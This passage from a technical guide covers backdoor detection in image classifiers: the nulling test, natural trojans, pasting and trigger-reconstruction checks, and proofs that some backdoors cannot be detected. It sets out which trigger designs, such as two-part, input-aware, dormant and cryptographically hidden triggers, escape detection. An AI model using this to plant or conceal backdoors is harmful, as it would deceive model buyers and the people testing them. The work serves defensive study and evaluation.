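Here $b_\perp$ is the part of that term that no linear combination of the class's clean images can reproduce. Among unit-length inputs orthogonal to the clean images, the highest logit is $\lVert b_\perp\rVert$ for the target class and zero for the other classes. The argument holds only if the clean images don't span the whole input space. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class but only 3,072 numbers per image, so a class's images could span the whole space and make $b_\perp$ zero.

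For a real network, the method relaxes the requirement and works on the activations of the last convolutional layer:

1. Run ten clean images of the class through the network and record their activations.
2. Learn a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each activation, such that the network recognises the class from the masked activations and fails to recognise it from the rest.
3. Run an existing detector's search for that class, with a penalty when the activations of the input it is building point in the same direction as the masked ones.

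The penalty can be added to any detector that works by optimisation. Yang and colleagues tried it on MM-BD, *Neural Cleanse* and PT-RED, which looks for the smallest change that moves images from one class to another. The table shows the percentage of clean models that each detector judged clean, without and with the penalty.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | TinyImageNet (40 classes) |
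|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 86, then 96 | 76, then 86 | 78, then 88 |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 72, then 70 | 62, then 74 | 10, then 28 |
| PT-RED | 62, then 72 | 42, then 66 | 100, then 100 |

Each figure comes from ten clean models tested five times, so a different verdict on one model can shift the figure by ten points. The improvement is still fairly consistent, and it did not come from making the detectors more lenient. For example, MM-BD's detection rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 66% to 96% for a small patch trigger that worked on images from only one class.

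Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method with a trigger made of the target class's ordinary features. They blended pieces of a dog's face into other images and labelled them "dog". At the strongest blend, the triggered images were almost as similar to real dogs in their masked activations as real dogs were to each other, with average similarities of 0.64 and 0.67. The penalised MM-BD still detected 90% of these backdoors.

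Nulling involves no optimisation, so the penalty can't be applied. A simple substitute is to compare each class's score with the scores for the same class in the reference models. In a constructed example, class 1 usually scores 0.30 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.05, and class 7 scores 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a suspect model, class 1 scores 0.31 and class 7 scores 0.25. The highest score, 0.31, looks ordinary, but class 7 is 22 standard deviations above its usual level. The tester can use the largest deviation as the model's overall score, provided they measure each of the 20 models against the other 19, so that the suspect is scored in the same way as the others.

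### Natural trojans

A clean model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of that class. The IARPA programme's example is a model that associates cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural trojans", or "natural vulnerabilities" when they want to avoid implying that someone intended them.

A team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory began by finding the clean models that the programme's detectors often wrongly flagged as backdoored. For each of the first twelve rounds, which covered text as well as images, it took the best detector from each competing team and selected the clean models that at least half of these detectors flagged. This gave 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, and the share in a single round ranged from 1% to 14%.

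The team then compared the training settings of these models with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In round 4, the only setting that stood out was adversarial training, in which a network trains on deliberately altered inputs to become harder to fool. The misjudged models tended to have received a stronger form of it. In round 5, half of the misjudged models came from one of the eleven datasets. The team does not claim that these settings caused the errors, because the patterns did not recur in every round and many models with the same settings were not misjudged. It would still be wise to train the reference models the same way as the suspect, as far as the tester can find out how it was trained.

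In a second study, the team searched the round 11 models for patches that behave like triggers. For each model, clean or backdoored, they optimised a patch to send images to one wrong class, and repeated this from five starting points. A patch 48 pixels wide in the corner of a 256-pixel image nearly always succeeded, because it was large enough for the model to treat it as the main sign. At 16 pixels, the typical success rate was below 20%, although a few models were far more vulnerable. Small patches on the sign itself, which most resembled the planted triggers, succeeded more often than small patches in the corner.

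The team set aside patches that reproduced a planted trigger and found that clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable to the rest. Finding a pattern that forces a class is therefore not enough to show that a model has a backdoor. The planted triggers worked almost every time because the programme had designed them to, while natural ones were generally less reliable.

The same chapter has a way of measuring shortcuts directly. The researchers trained a vision transformer to sort satellite images into about 60 kinds of place, such as airports and hospitals, with 67% accuracy. For one kind of place at a time, they compared the model's error rate $e_1$ on $n_1$ images that share some incidental circumstance with its error rate $e_2$ on the other $n_2$ images:

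$$S=\frac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt{e(1-e)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $e$ is the error rate on both groups together. If the circumstance made no difference, $S$ would rarely fall outside the range −2 to 2. For military facilities, $S$ reached −14.3 for the hour between 8 and 9 o'clock and −15.5 for a band of five map zones. The researchers kept the most extreme value from many windows, which exaggerates $S$, but values this large would still be significant after any reasonable correction. They have not yet tested whether models with strong shortcuts also set off backdoor detectors.

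A shortcut might also affect nulling. Suppose a model associates sports fields with schools. If a military base has a football pitch, covering the pitch could raise the model's confidence in "military facility". Filling the removed areas with green could raise its confidence in "school" on all sorts of images, which would look much more like a backdoor. Signs of a shortcut are that real photographs of the class often contain the feature and that separately trained models respond to it in the same way.

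### Planted trigger or natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without further assumptions. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The labels were still correct, and cats in hats are at least plausible, but adding a hat to pictures of other things pushed the trained model towards "cat".

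An ordinary object can also act like a backdoor trigger when nobody has tampered with the model or its training data. Because of the kind of pictures in ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, adding a tennis ball to a different picture can be enough to make a model label it "tennis ball". Earlier work found that deer antlers have a similar effect in models trained on CIFAR-10.

The argument is roughly that a trigger is anything that produces a chosen class when added to an input, and natural features can do this too. Telling the two apart from the data would require knowing which features belong in natural images and how often they should occur, but no such description exists. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not, and fails when that assumption is false. *Neural Cleanse* assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Other methods assume that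 triggered images form a separate group inside the network, and an attacker who knows this can train the model so that they don't.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the average output on images with a certain feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ other images with it. The strength of the feature is then

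$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

which is the effect of one more example. A red square that always comes with the same label would have a large effect, while more sky or grass would change little. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, they reason, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no grounds for singling out the planted one. To illustrate the measure, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a CIFAR-10 training set in which 1% of the images had a red square. A nulling tester cannot use the measure because it requires the training data.

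One can object that intent matters as well as effects, since a supplier who plants a trigger is dishonest and one whose photographs happen to include many cats in hats is not, even if the two models behave identically. Khaddaj and colleagues would probably agree, but the difference is in how the data was produced, and the model may contain no trace of it.

The nulling test won't flag the suspect model's tennis-ball association if the reference models have learned it too, even though an attacker could exploit it. The test might also flag a model that nobody attacked, for example if the supplier's honest data contained an unusual number of hats. A confirmed alarm can therefore support the claim that the model has an unusual pattern that produces class 7, but showing that somebody planted the pattern requires evidence about where it came from.

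### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

The table shows how a tester might read each check on the flagged model from the running example. The "pattern" is the white corner.

| Check | Suggests a harmless cause | Keeps the suspicion alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat with other fills | Every fill gives the jump, even realistic inpainting | Only white or something close to it works |
| 2. Repeat on fresh images | The effect shrinks to what clean models show | About 60% of images still move to class 7 |
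| 3. Paste the pattern into other images | It works on one or two similar classes | It works on nearly all classes |
| 4. Reconstruct a trigger for class 7 | The smallest one is as large as in clean models | It is much smaller, and lies in the same corner |
| 5. Try an independently trained model | The pattern gives class 7 there too | The pattern does nothing there |

The first check mainly separates the effect of removing part of the image from the effect of what the tester put in its place. If only a white square produces the effect, it helps to change the shade gradually and to move the square around the picture. A square that merely looks like an envelope should work in many places, while a trigger that was always in one corner during training may work only there. This is weak evidence at most, since attackers can train a model to respond to a trigger in several positions.

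Fresh images matter because the search picked the most successful of many patches. In the constructed clean model from the discussion of class scores, the best patch moved three or four of 90 images by luck, and we would expect it to move about one of 90 new images. The second check tests a single patch, fill and class, which largely removes this kind of luck. If possible, the new images should come from a different source, in case the first set contained watermarks or triggers.

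### Pasting the pattern into other images

Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, use pasting to rule out false alarms caused by covering. Their system, NEO, examines images while the model is in service:

1. Find the image's dominant colour by sorting its pixels into three colour groups and taking the centre of the largest.
2. Cover random places with a square of this colour until the model's answer changes, say from class 7 to class 2.
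3. Cut out the pixels that the square had covered and paste them at the same position in clean images of class 2.
4. If enough of those images change class, treat the pixels as a trigger. Otherwise, blame the covering square.

They set the threshold in the last step by pasting random pieces of clean images into 1,000 others, repeating this ten times, and counting how often the pasting alone changed the classifier's answer. They chose 80% for American traffic signs.

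In a stream of 500 traffic-sign images, 50 of which had a trigger, covering alone flagged 40 of the triggered images and 15 of the 450 clean ones. The pasting check then reduced the false alarms to 8 and the correct detections to 38. Over the whole test, NEO found 76% of the triggered images for traffic signs, 86% for faces and 100% for handwritten digits.

A nulling tester starts from clean images, so the piece to paste onto other images is usually the fill that replaced the removed pixels. Pasting the removed pixels is also useful. If they move other images towards the class of the image they came from, they may be a strong natural feature, or the image supplied as clean may have contained the trigger. Whichever piece is pasted, only moves into the suspected class should count. Udeshi and colleagues describe such moves in their text, but their written algorithm counts any change of answer,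 including one that occurs only because the pasted piece hides part of the object.

*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses an attribution map instead of random covering to choose the region to paste. It first flags images whose maps look unlike those of clean images. From each flagged image, it keeps the features whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean, inserts them into 100 clean images from other classes, and reports a trigger if the model assigns at least half of these to the suspected class. Kiourti and colleagues set the first stage to flag images very readily, so the results, averaged over some 400 backdoored models, show how much the insertion helps.

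| Image collection | Clean images flagged, before and after | Triggered images detected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 71.5%, then 0.5% | 98.8%, then 91.2% |
| Clothes | 70.9%, then 27.1% | 99.5%, then 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3%, then 15.0% | 99.2%, then 98.7% |
| German traffic signs | 71.1%, then 18.8% | 99.9%, then 99.4% |

Even after the insertion test, more than a quarter of the clean clothing images looked as if they contained a trigger. An obvious explanation is that some ordinary features, such as a tennis ball, can make the classifier predict their class even when pasted into another picture, so the test cannot distinguish them from a planted trigger.

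Pasting pixels also fails for triggers that change the whole picture. Using only pixels, Kiourti and colleagues detected 0.3% of the images with a photo-filter trigger. Adding activations from the network's inner layers raised detection to 94%, but it also raised false alarms on clean models from 2.8% to 14.7%. A tester who found the jump in confidence by removing a colour channel should, instead of pasting, remove the same channel from other images.

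STRIP, the run-time detector by Gao and colleagues, does nearly the reverse of pasting. It keeps the suspicious image and blends many other images over it. The predictions for a clean image then vary widely, but if the image has a trigger, the model may keep predicting the target class. In one example, the model classified a handwritten 8 as various digits when other digits were blended with it, but classified the same 8 with a small square in the corner as 7 every time. STRIP measures this variety by entropy, which is zero if the prediction never changes, and flags an image if the entropy is too low.

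The warning sign in STRIP is a stable answer, because the images it examines may already contain the trigger. The nulling test starts from clean images, so there the warning sign is a changed answer. A tester can combine the two ideas at this stage by whitening the corner, then disturbing the rest of the picture and checking whether the model keeps answering class 7.

Gao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of clean images, and it let through fewer than 1% of triggered images overall. When Kiourti and colleagues ran STRIP on their own traffic-sign models, it caught only 26% of triggered images. They were presenting a rival method, and their tests included photo filters and triggers placed over the object. But they also show that blending can fail because it fades the trigger, and a white area in the other image can cancel it altogether. For the combined check, it is therefore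 better to keep the corner at full strength and change only the pixels around it.

### Reconstructing a trigger

The fourth check searches for the smallest pattern that sends other images to the suspected class. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues look for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(y,\,f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot t)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

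The first term is small when the model $f$ gives class $y$ for the stamped images. The second is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. The search adjusts the weight $\lambda$ to keep the pattern as small as possible while it still works on more than 99% of the clean images. The search needs gradients, so the tester must have access to the network itself.

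In models for digits and traffic signs, the planted trigger covered 16 pixels, and the reconstructed triggers had sizes of 12.0 and 14.7. The reconstruction was in the right place in all four models whose trigger was planted through the training data. In two face-recognition models attacked in another way, it was less than a sixth of the original trigger's size and in a different place, but worked just as well. A model may therefore still have a backdoor even if the reconstruction misses the white corner.

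The tester can also check whether the white corner and the reconstructed trigger activate the same neurons. Wang and colleagues looked at the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activations differed most between clean and triggered images. On average, these neurons were 3.5 to 7 times as active on images with the reconstructed trigger as on clean images, and the original trigger activated them too. If the corner activates the same neurons as the reconstruction, both probably cause the same behaviour.

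These searches do find planted triggers. The round 11 study described by Reese and colleagues looked at small patches on signs that worked more than 80% of the time in backdoored models. When the images came from a class the planted trigger was meant to affect, 73% of these patches sent them to the trigger's own target. But the same study also found trigger-like patches in clean models, and *Neural Cleanse* wrongly flagged 28% of clean CIFAR-10 models in tests by Yang and colleagues. The useful comparison is between the size of the reconstruction for class 7 in the suspect model and its size in the reference models.

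### An independently trained model

Whitening that corner had little effect on the reference models, so the tester already has part of the answer to the last question. To learn more from the last check, the tester has to either try the reconstructed trigger on those models too or train a new model that resembles the suspect more closely. If the supplier used adversarial training, for instance, the tester should use it for the new model too, given the Johns Hopkins results. The new model's training data must come from a source the supplier does not control. If the white corner affects the new model but not the reference models, the training method is a likely cause.

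If the new model also doesn't respond to the pattern, only the suspect model does, perhaps because of an attack or because of an oddity in data that nobody tampered with. The supplier could help settle this by releasing the training data, which the tester could search for images with a white corner labeled class 7. A few hundred such images that plainly show something other than class 7 would be better evidence of an attack than any of the five checks. If the labels were correct, as with the cats in hats, the tester still wouldn't know whether there had been an attack.

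## Backdoors the test is likely to miss

The tester can also pass a model that has a backdoor. On a clean image, the fill can set off a backdoor only if it looks enough like the trigger, and covering part of the image can help the target class only if the model already leans towards that class. The test will probably miss a backdoor that needs anything else. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens, so the misses below are inferred from how nulling works, except where an experiment is named.

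### What a flat fill can imitate

In the MM-BD paper, Wang and colleagues give formulas for three common kinds of trigger. We can compare the change each trigger makes to an image $x$ with the change that nulling makes. Here $m$ is the mask, $f$ the fill, $u$ the trigger's pixels, $v$ a fixed faint pattern and $\alpha$ a small blending factor.

| What alters the image | Change to the image |
|---|---|
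| Nulling | $m\odot(f-x)$ |
| Patch trigger | $m\odot(u-x)$ |
| Blended trigger | $\alpha\,m\odot(u-x)$ |
| Additive trigger | $v$ |

Nulling can reproduce a patch trigger exactly if the trigger is a single colour and the tester happens to fill that area with the same colour. It cannot reproduce an additive trigger, because an additive trigger changes every picture by the same amount, while the change from a fill depends on what the fill covers.

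The next table extends the comparison to other triggers. The runs are for one model and the 100 images of the running example, unless the table gives another number of images. The reference models need the same runs.

| Trigger | Would flat patches set it off? | Change to the test that might help | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of one colour | Yes, if colour and place roughly match | Eight strong colours | 51,200 |
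| Patterned patch | Probably not | 77 patches of noise, the same for every image | 492,800 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | Almost certainly not | Noise over the whole image, as in *CBD*, on ten images | 10,240 |
| Slight warp | Almost certainly not | Ten random warps | 1,000 |
| Pattern of waves | Probably not | Adding single waves instead of deleting them | 204,800 |
| Several separate parts | Not one patch at a time | All pairs of patches, with one fill | 201,600 |
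| Different pattern for each image | Not with one patch for all images | Scoring the best patch for each image | None extra |
| Natural object | Only if a flat shape resembles it | Pasting in 50 common objects | 5,000 |
| Any trigger that works on one source class | Yes, but the score stays low | Scoring each pair of classes, with 50 images per class | 32,000 |

### Patterned, faint and warped triggers

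An attacker has no reason to choose a plain square as the trigger. *DeBackdoor* (2025) tested its detector for backdoored models on patch triggers whose pixels were 0 or 1 at random. Suppose such a trigger fills a 4 by 4 patch with eight white pixels (1) and eight black pixels (0), and a neuron adds up the brightness of the pixels that should be white and subtracts the brightness of those that should be black. The trigger gives a response of 8. A plain square of any shade gives 0 because the two halves cancel, so trying more shades won't help.

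Patches of random black and white pixels do better. Getting half the full response requires 12 of the 16 pixels to match the trigger. About one random patch in 26 does this, so 77 patches give a 95% chance of at least one match. The tester has to use the same 77 patches on every image, because the class score depends on finding one change that works on many images. The method soon becomes impractical for larger triggers, since only about one random patch in 26,000 produces half the response to an 8 by 8 pattern.

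A faint pattern over the whole image is even harder to detect. Suppose the trigger raises or lowers each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model responds to the sum of changes in the trigger's direction minus the sum of changes against it. The trigger's total is about 307. Whitening one patch of a mid-grey picture changes 48 values by 0.5 each, but about half of these changes go against the trigger, typically leaving a total about 1% as large as the trigger's. Even whitening the entire picture would typically reach only 9%. A tester who suspects faint patterns should also use the noise test from *CBD*, because its certificate is strongest for these triggers.

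Some published successes against "blended" triggers involve small triggers rather than patterns that cover the whole image. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a defence that checks incoming images while the model is in service. TRIM divides an image into regions, paints over one region at a time with plausible content, and treats a region as suspicious if the model's answer changes. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack success rate of blended triggers from 100% to about 6%. But the triggers in that test were only three pixels wide, and TRIM skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the image. The result is therefore weak evidence about patterns that cover the whole image.

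Some triggers move pixels instead of recolouring them. WaNet, one of the attacks that Mirzaei and colleagues used, warps the picture so slightly that people can hardly see it. A flat patch does not reproduce this distortion. The tester could apply small warps to the clean images and score the results as usual. This takes few runs, but there are endless possible warps, and a backdoored model may respond to only one.

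The test is likely to miss triggers in the frequency domain because nulling a frequency only removes what the image already contains there. An ordinary photograph contains little detail at any one high frequency, so removing it changes very little, and the change differs from picture to picture. Adding a wave of fixed strength would imitate the trigger better. This isn't strictly nulling, but neither is filling a dark corner with white. A single-channel image of 32 by 32 pixels is a sum of 514 waves with different frequencies and directions, and trying each wave in four positions takes about as many runs as nulling every pair of patches.

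### A trigger in two parts

A complete test can also fail to detect the neuron that responds only when two opposite corners are white, which the greedy search could not find. Suppose the company's classifier contains this neuron, and the neuron's target is class 7. The numbers are again made up.

| Patches filled with white | Images that move to class 7 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top left corner | 0 of 90 | 0 |
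| Bottom right corner | 1 of 90 | 0.01 |
| Best single patch, near the middle | 4 of 90 | 0.04 |
| Both corners | 84 of 90 | 0.93 |

The tester nulls each patch separately, and no class scores above 0.05. All 19 reference models score at least that much, so the conformal p-value is 1, the least suspicious value possible. The tester passes the model, even though changing 3% of the picture would make it classify nearly every image as class 7.

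Searching all pairs finds the two corners. It also raises the reference models' scores, but a suspect scoring 0.93 would still stand out if theirs reached 0.25.

The search grows quickly if the two parts have different colours. With four fills, each pair has 16 colour combinations, which makes 32,256 altered versions of every image, or about 3.2 million runs for one model. Random groups again need fewer runs. If the tester nulls eight patches at a time and picks one of the four fills at random for each, about 3,450 groups have a 95% chance of including the right pair in the right colours. As before, this works only if the other six patches do not hide the effect.

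A backdoor that needs all its parts would be harder for a nulling tester to find. It is easier to stop with a defence that removes parts of an image containing the trigger, because removing any one part of the trigger may be enough. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, one such defence, TRIM, lowered the success rate of a distributed trigger from 88% to 2%. Two triggers that each work alone would be easier for a nulling tester, which needs to find only one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy expect them to be harder for a removal defence, because the model's answer stays the same after one is removed. TRIM still lowered the success rate from 92% to 3% in their experiment with two triggers, but they warn that it can miss interacting parts that have no visible effect one at a time.

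### Backdoors that act on only some images

Some attackers design a backdoor to work on only one class, for instance stop signs but no other signs. The class score averages over all the other classes, which hides such a backdoor. In the running example, each source class has only ten of the 90 images. If a white corner moves all ten images from one class to class 7 and none of the rest, the score is 0.11, well within the reference models' range of 0.05 to 0.14. The detector of Sikka and colleagues had the same weakness.

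The tester can score each pair of source and target class separately without running the model again. Scored this way, the right pair in the example gets 1.0. But with ten images per class, chance also produces high scores. If each nulled image has a 1% chance of moving to any particular wrong class, the highest score across the 90 pairs and 64 patches will usually reach 0.2 or 0.3 in a clean model. Using more images per class lowers these chance scores.

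The test assumes that all images share the same patch, so it is likely to miss a trigger that differs from image to image. For example, a white square might set off the backdoor in every picture, but its position might vary among the 64 places. Removing any one place then takes the trigger out of only one or two images out of 90, and the model looks clean. If the tester uses the same results to pick the best place for each image separately, the score rises to 1.0, compared with 0.47 for the constructed clean model from the discussion of class scores.

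Real attacks are harder to detect because the trigger's pattern changes as well as its position. Input-aware attacks adapt the trigger to the features of the picture, and Mirzaei and colleagues describe another attack whose triggers are invisible and tailored to each image. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that one attack with input-dependent triggers trains the model to tell its triggers apart from other disturbances. The near misses that the nulling test depends on may then have no effect. TRIM was also least effective against input-aware triggers, leaving them with a success rate of 16%, compared with less than 10% for every other attack.

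Triggers that are ordinary objects are also hard to detect with this test. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes as examples, and reports that such triggers work under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and picture quality. A yellow square could pass for a Post-it note, but no flat fill looks much like a pair of sunglasses. The tester could paste cut-out objects into the clean images, or choose clean images that already contain many everyday objects and check whether confidence falls when one is removed. Neither method helps if the attacker chose an object that the tester didn't think of.

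In one of the *DeBackdoor* experiments, the trigger was a green meadow, a natural feature of pictures in the class "ram". Filling much of a picture with green might sharply raise the backdoored model's confidence in the target class. But it could also raise clean models' confidence in whichever classes they associate with meadows. That would raise the threshold, and the backdoor might be mistaken for an ordinary shortcut.

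### Backdoors that are inactive during the test

Unlike the backdoors above, some are inactive in the model the tester runs, so the test is likely to miss them. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes an attack on image models that stays dormant until the buyer adapts the model to a new task. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes a model that behaves normally on its own but misclassifies triggered images when it runs on a tampered chip.

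No choice of patch, fill or group size will reveal a backdoor that isn't yet working. The tester should therefore test the system in the form in which people will use it, after any adaptation and on the final hardware, and repeat the test when either changes. For a fair comparison, the reference models need the same adaptation. The tester can also run the altered images on both the final device and a trusted computer, because differences larger than rounding errors would need an explanation. These steps don't remove the test's other blind spots. Reese and colleagues advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard, and to combine checks on where the data and the model came from with filtering and monitoring during use.

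### Why no test can find every backdoor

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that any backdoor test, however clever, has blind spots. In their set-up, a coin toss decides whether an attacker has replaced part of the training data, and the detector has to work out the result from the trained network and some clean samples. For the proof, they make the task easier than it would be in practice by giving the detector the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

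Even so, if there are infinitely many possible data points, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible data points is finite, say $|\mathcal{X}|$, a detector that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ needs at least about

$$N\approx\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training examples, where $\beta$ limits how far clean and backdoored data may overlap. For images of the size used in CIFAR-10, an error of 10% and a $\beta$ of 0.001, that is more than $10^{3697}$ images. For a small table of flower measurements, the formula gives only about 60.

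The first number looks worse than it is because the theorem covers every conceivable kind of clean data, including collections that look nothing like photographs. The theorem rules out only detectors that work without any assumptions, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific circumstances. The nulling test depends on a fill resembling the trigger or the model leaning towards the target class, and it fails when neither is true. An attacker who knows the test can also train a model to pass it, and Pichler and colleagues argue that anyone designing a detector should assume that attackers can do this.

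Cryptography can also hide a backdoor from this test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to give any classifier a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use. If digital signatures are secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Nulled images are inputs too, so a tester who nulls a million patches gets the answers that the clean original would have given, whatever combination of fills and groups they use.

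Even a tester who can read the weights may miss a backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives the usual definitions. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can recognise it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if this remains true when the algorithm also has the complete architecture and weights. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved the stronger kind only for simple models, such as networks with one hidden layer. They also suspect that backdoors planted through altered training data would not qualify as undetectable, because such data tends to leave statistical traces. The familiar attacks with stickers and squares therefore probably do not qualify.

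Later work has tried to bring such guarantees closer to modern networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims a cryptographic guarantee for convolutional and transformer image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further in one respect, because even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector that has all the weights. Its proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the image, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink the differences between their inputs too much.

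Their backdoor also works differently from a sticker that forces a chosen class. For any input, its owner can find a very different input that the network treats as nearly the same. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, and the only difference is that nobody can feasibly find them.

### When the defender has an input to judge

The prospects improve if the defender only has to judge one particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this as a game:

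1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

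The second step is the important assumption. If the attacker could pick the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell which it was. Real attackers do pick their triggers, as Gu and colleagues did with the pixel in the dark corner, so the result doesn't guarantee a defense against them.

With unlimited computing time, the defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, but not otherwise. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every possible combination of answers.

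The defender can detect a backdoor trigger by training several new functions, each on a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, and comparing their majority output on the input in question with the suspect function's. If the original function $f$ and its backdoored version $f^*$ disagree on at most one in a million inputs ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), a sample of 200,000 outputs has at most a 20% chance of including any point where they disagree. Most of the new functions therefore learn only the original behaviour, and the defender rejects the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function.

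This can take far too long in practice. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of reasonable size, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that the defender learns nothing from its structure. Small decision trees do have an efficient defence. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to follow the input down the tree and reject it if the path is unusually long.

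The nulling test examines a model without a particular input to judge. A defender who has such an input can compare the model's answer with the one a clean model would probably give. A tester with only the model has to search some $10^{7398}$ possible small colour pictures for one that triggers the backdoor. The result of Goldwasser and colleagues implies that this search can be infeasible even when a backdoor exists. Christiano and colleagues cite these undetectable backdoors as their reason for studying detection at run time, when the defender has an input to judge.

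Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider disabling a backdoor without finding it. The user adds random noise to several copies of each image, runs the model on them and combines the answers, so that a small trigger loses its effect. This works only if the user knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. The noise needed to counter a large trigger could also ruin the model's answers on clean images.

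## Measuring whether the test works

The nulling test seems to have no published detection rate, so testers who want to know how far to trust its results have to run it on many models they already know to be clean or backdoored. The choice of models matters as much as their number, because the clean and backdoored models can differ in ways unrelated to backdoors.

### Choosing the models

If the clean models in a trial are 90% accurate on clean images and the backdoored ones only 83%, the test could separate the two groups by detecting low accuracy rather than backdoors. A less accurate model probably changes its answer more readily when a patch is missing. Reese and colleagues call misclassification and overall accuracy significant confounders in IARPA's TrojAI programme. Detectors there often flagged models that merely confused some classes, and the competing teams had to write filters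 to remove these false alarms. The programme set aside models that didn't meet its accuracy requirement.

The clean and backdoored models should have the same architectures, training data, training methods and range of accuracies, and each model should start from its own random weights. The tester can check this by trying to tell the two groups apart by accuracy alone. If this works better than guessing, the groups don't match. The tester should also confirm that every backdoor works, for example by requiring an attack success rate of at least 95%.

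Nulling also needs a control for exposure to white squares during training. A backdoored model may have trained on thousands of them, and this alone could change how it responds to a white fill. Some of the clean models should therefore train on the same stamped images with the correct labels. If they score as high as the backdoored models, the test is detecting exposure to the squares rather than a backdoor.

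A constructed design for the ten-class task of the running example could look like this:

| Group | Models | Triggers | Architectures | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 60 clean, 60 backdoored | Plain and patterned squares | Two convolutional networks | Choosing fills, group sizes and the score |
| Reference | 99 clean of each architecture | None | The same two and a vision transformer | Setting the threshold |
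| Test | 300 clean, 300 backdoored | The same, plus filters, warps, two-part triggers and faint patterns | All three | Measuring detection and false alarms |

The tester never uses the test group to make a choice. The test group includes triggers and an architecture that were absent from development, because a test tuned on white-square triggers may detect little else. Similarly, the one-pixel signature was less accurate on an architecture outside its training set. For the vision transformer, the tester can set the threshold once with reference models of that architecture and once with the convolutional ones, to see how well the test works when a supplier doesn't disclose the architecture.

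A buyer may have only 19 reference models, and the false-alarm rate then depends on which 19 they train. The trial can simulate this by drawing 19 at random from the 99 reference models, judging the test group against them, and repeating the draw many times. The average of the results estimates the false-alarm rate a buyer can expect, and the spread shows how much that rate varies with the 19 models drawn.

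The evaluation could include harder triggers like those in the TrojAI models. Some worked only on one class, some only in a certain part of the picture, and some only in a certain colour. The TrojAI programme often also stamped triggers on images from other classes without changing their labels, so that the model learned the exact condition. A nulling test that relies on a fill being roughly the right colour in roughly the right place should do worse on these models than on *BadNets*-style ones.

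### The ROC curve

Each model in the test group gets a score $T$, and a threshold $\tau$ turns the scores into verdicts. Two rates then describe the result:

$$\text{detection rate}(\tau)=P(T\ge\tau\mid\text{backdoored}),\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}(\tau)=P(T\ge\tau\mid\text{clean})$$

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means that every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one.

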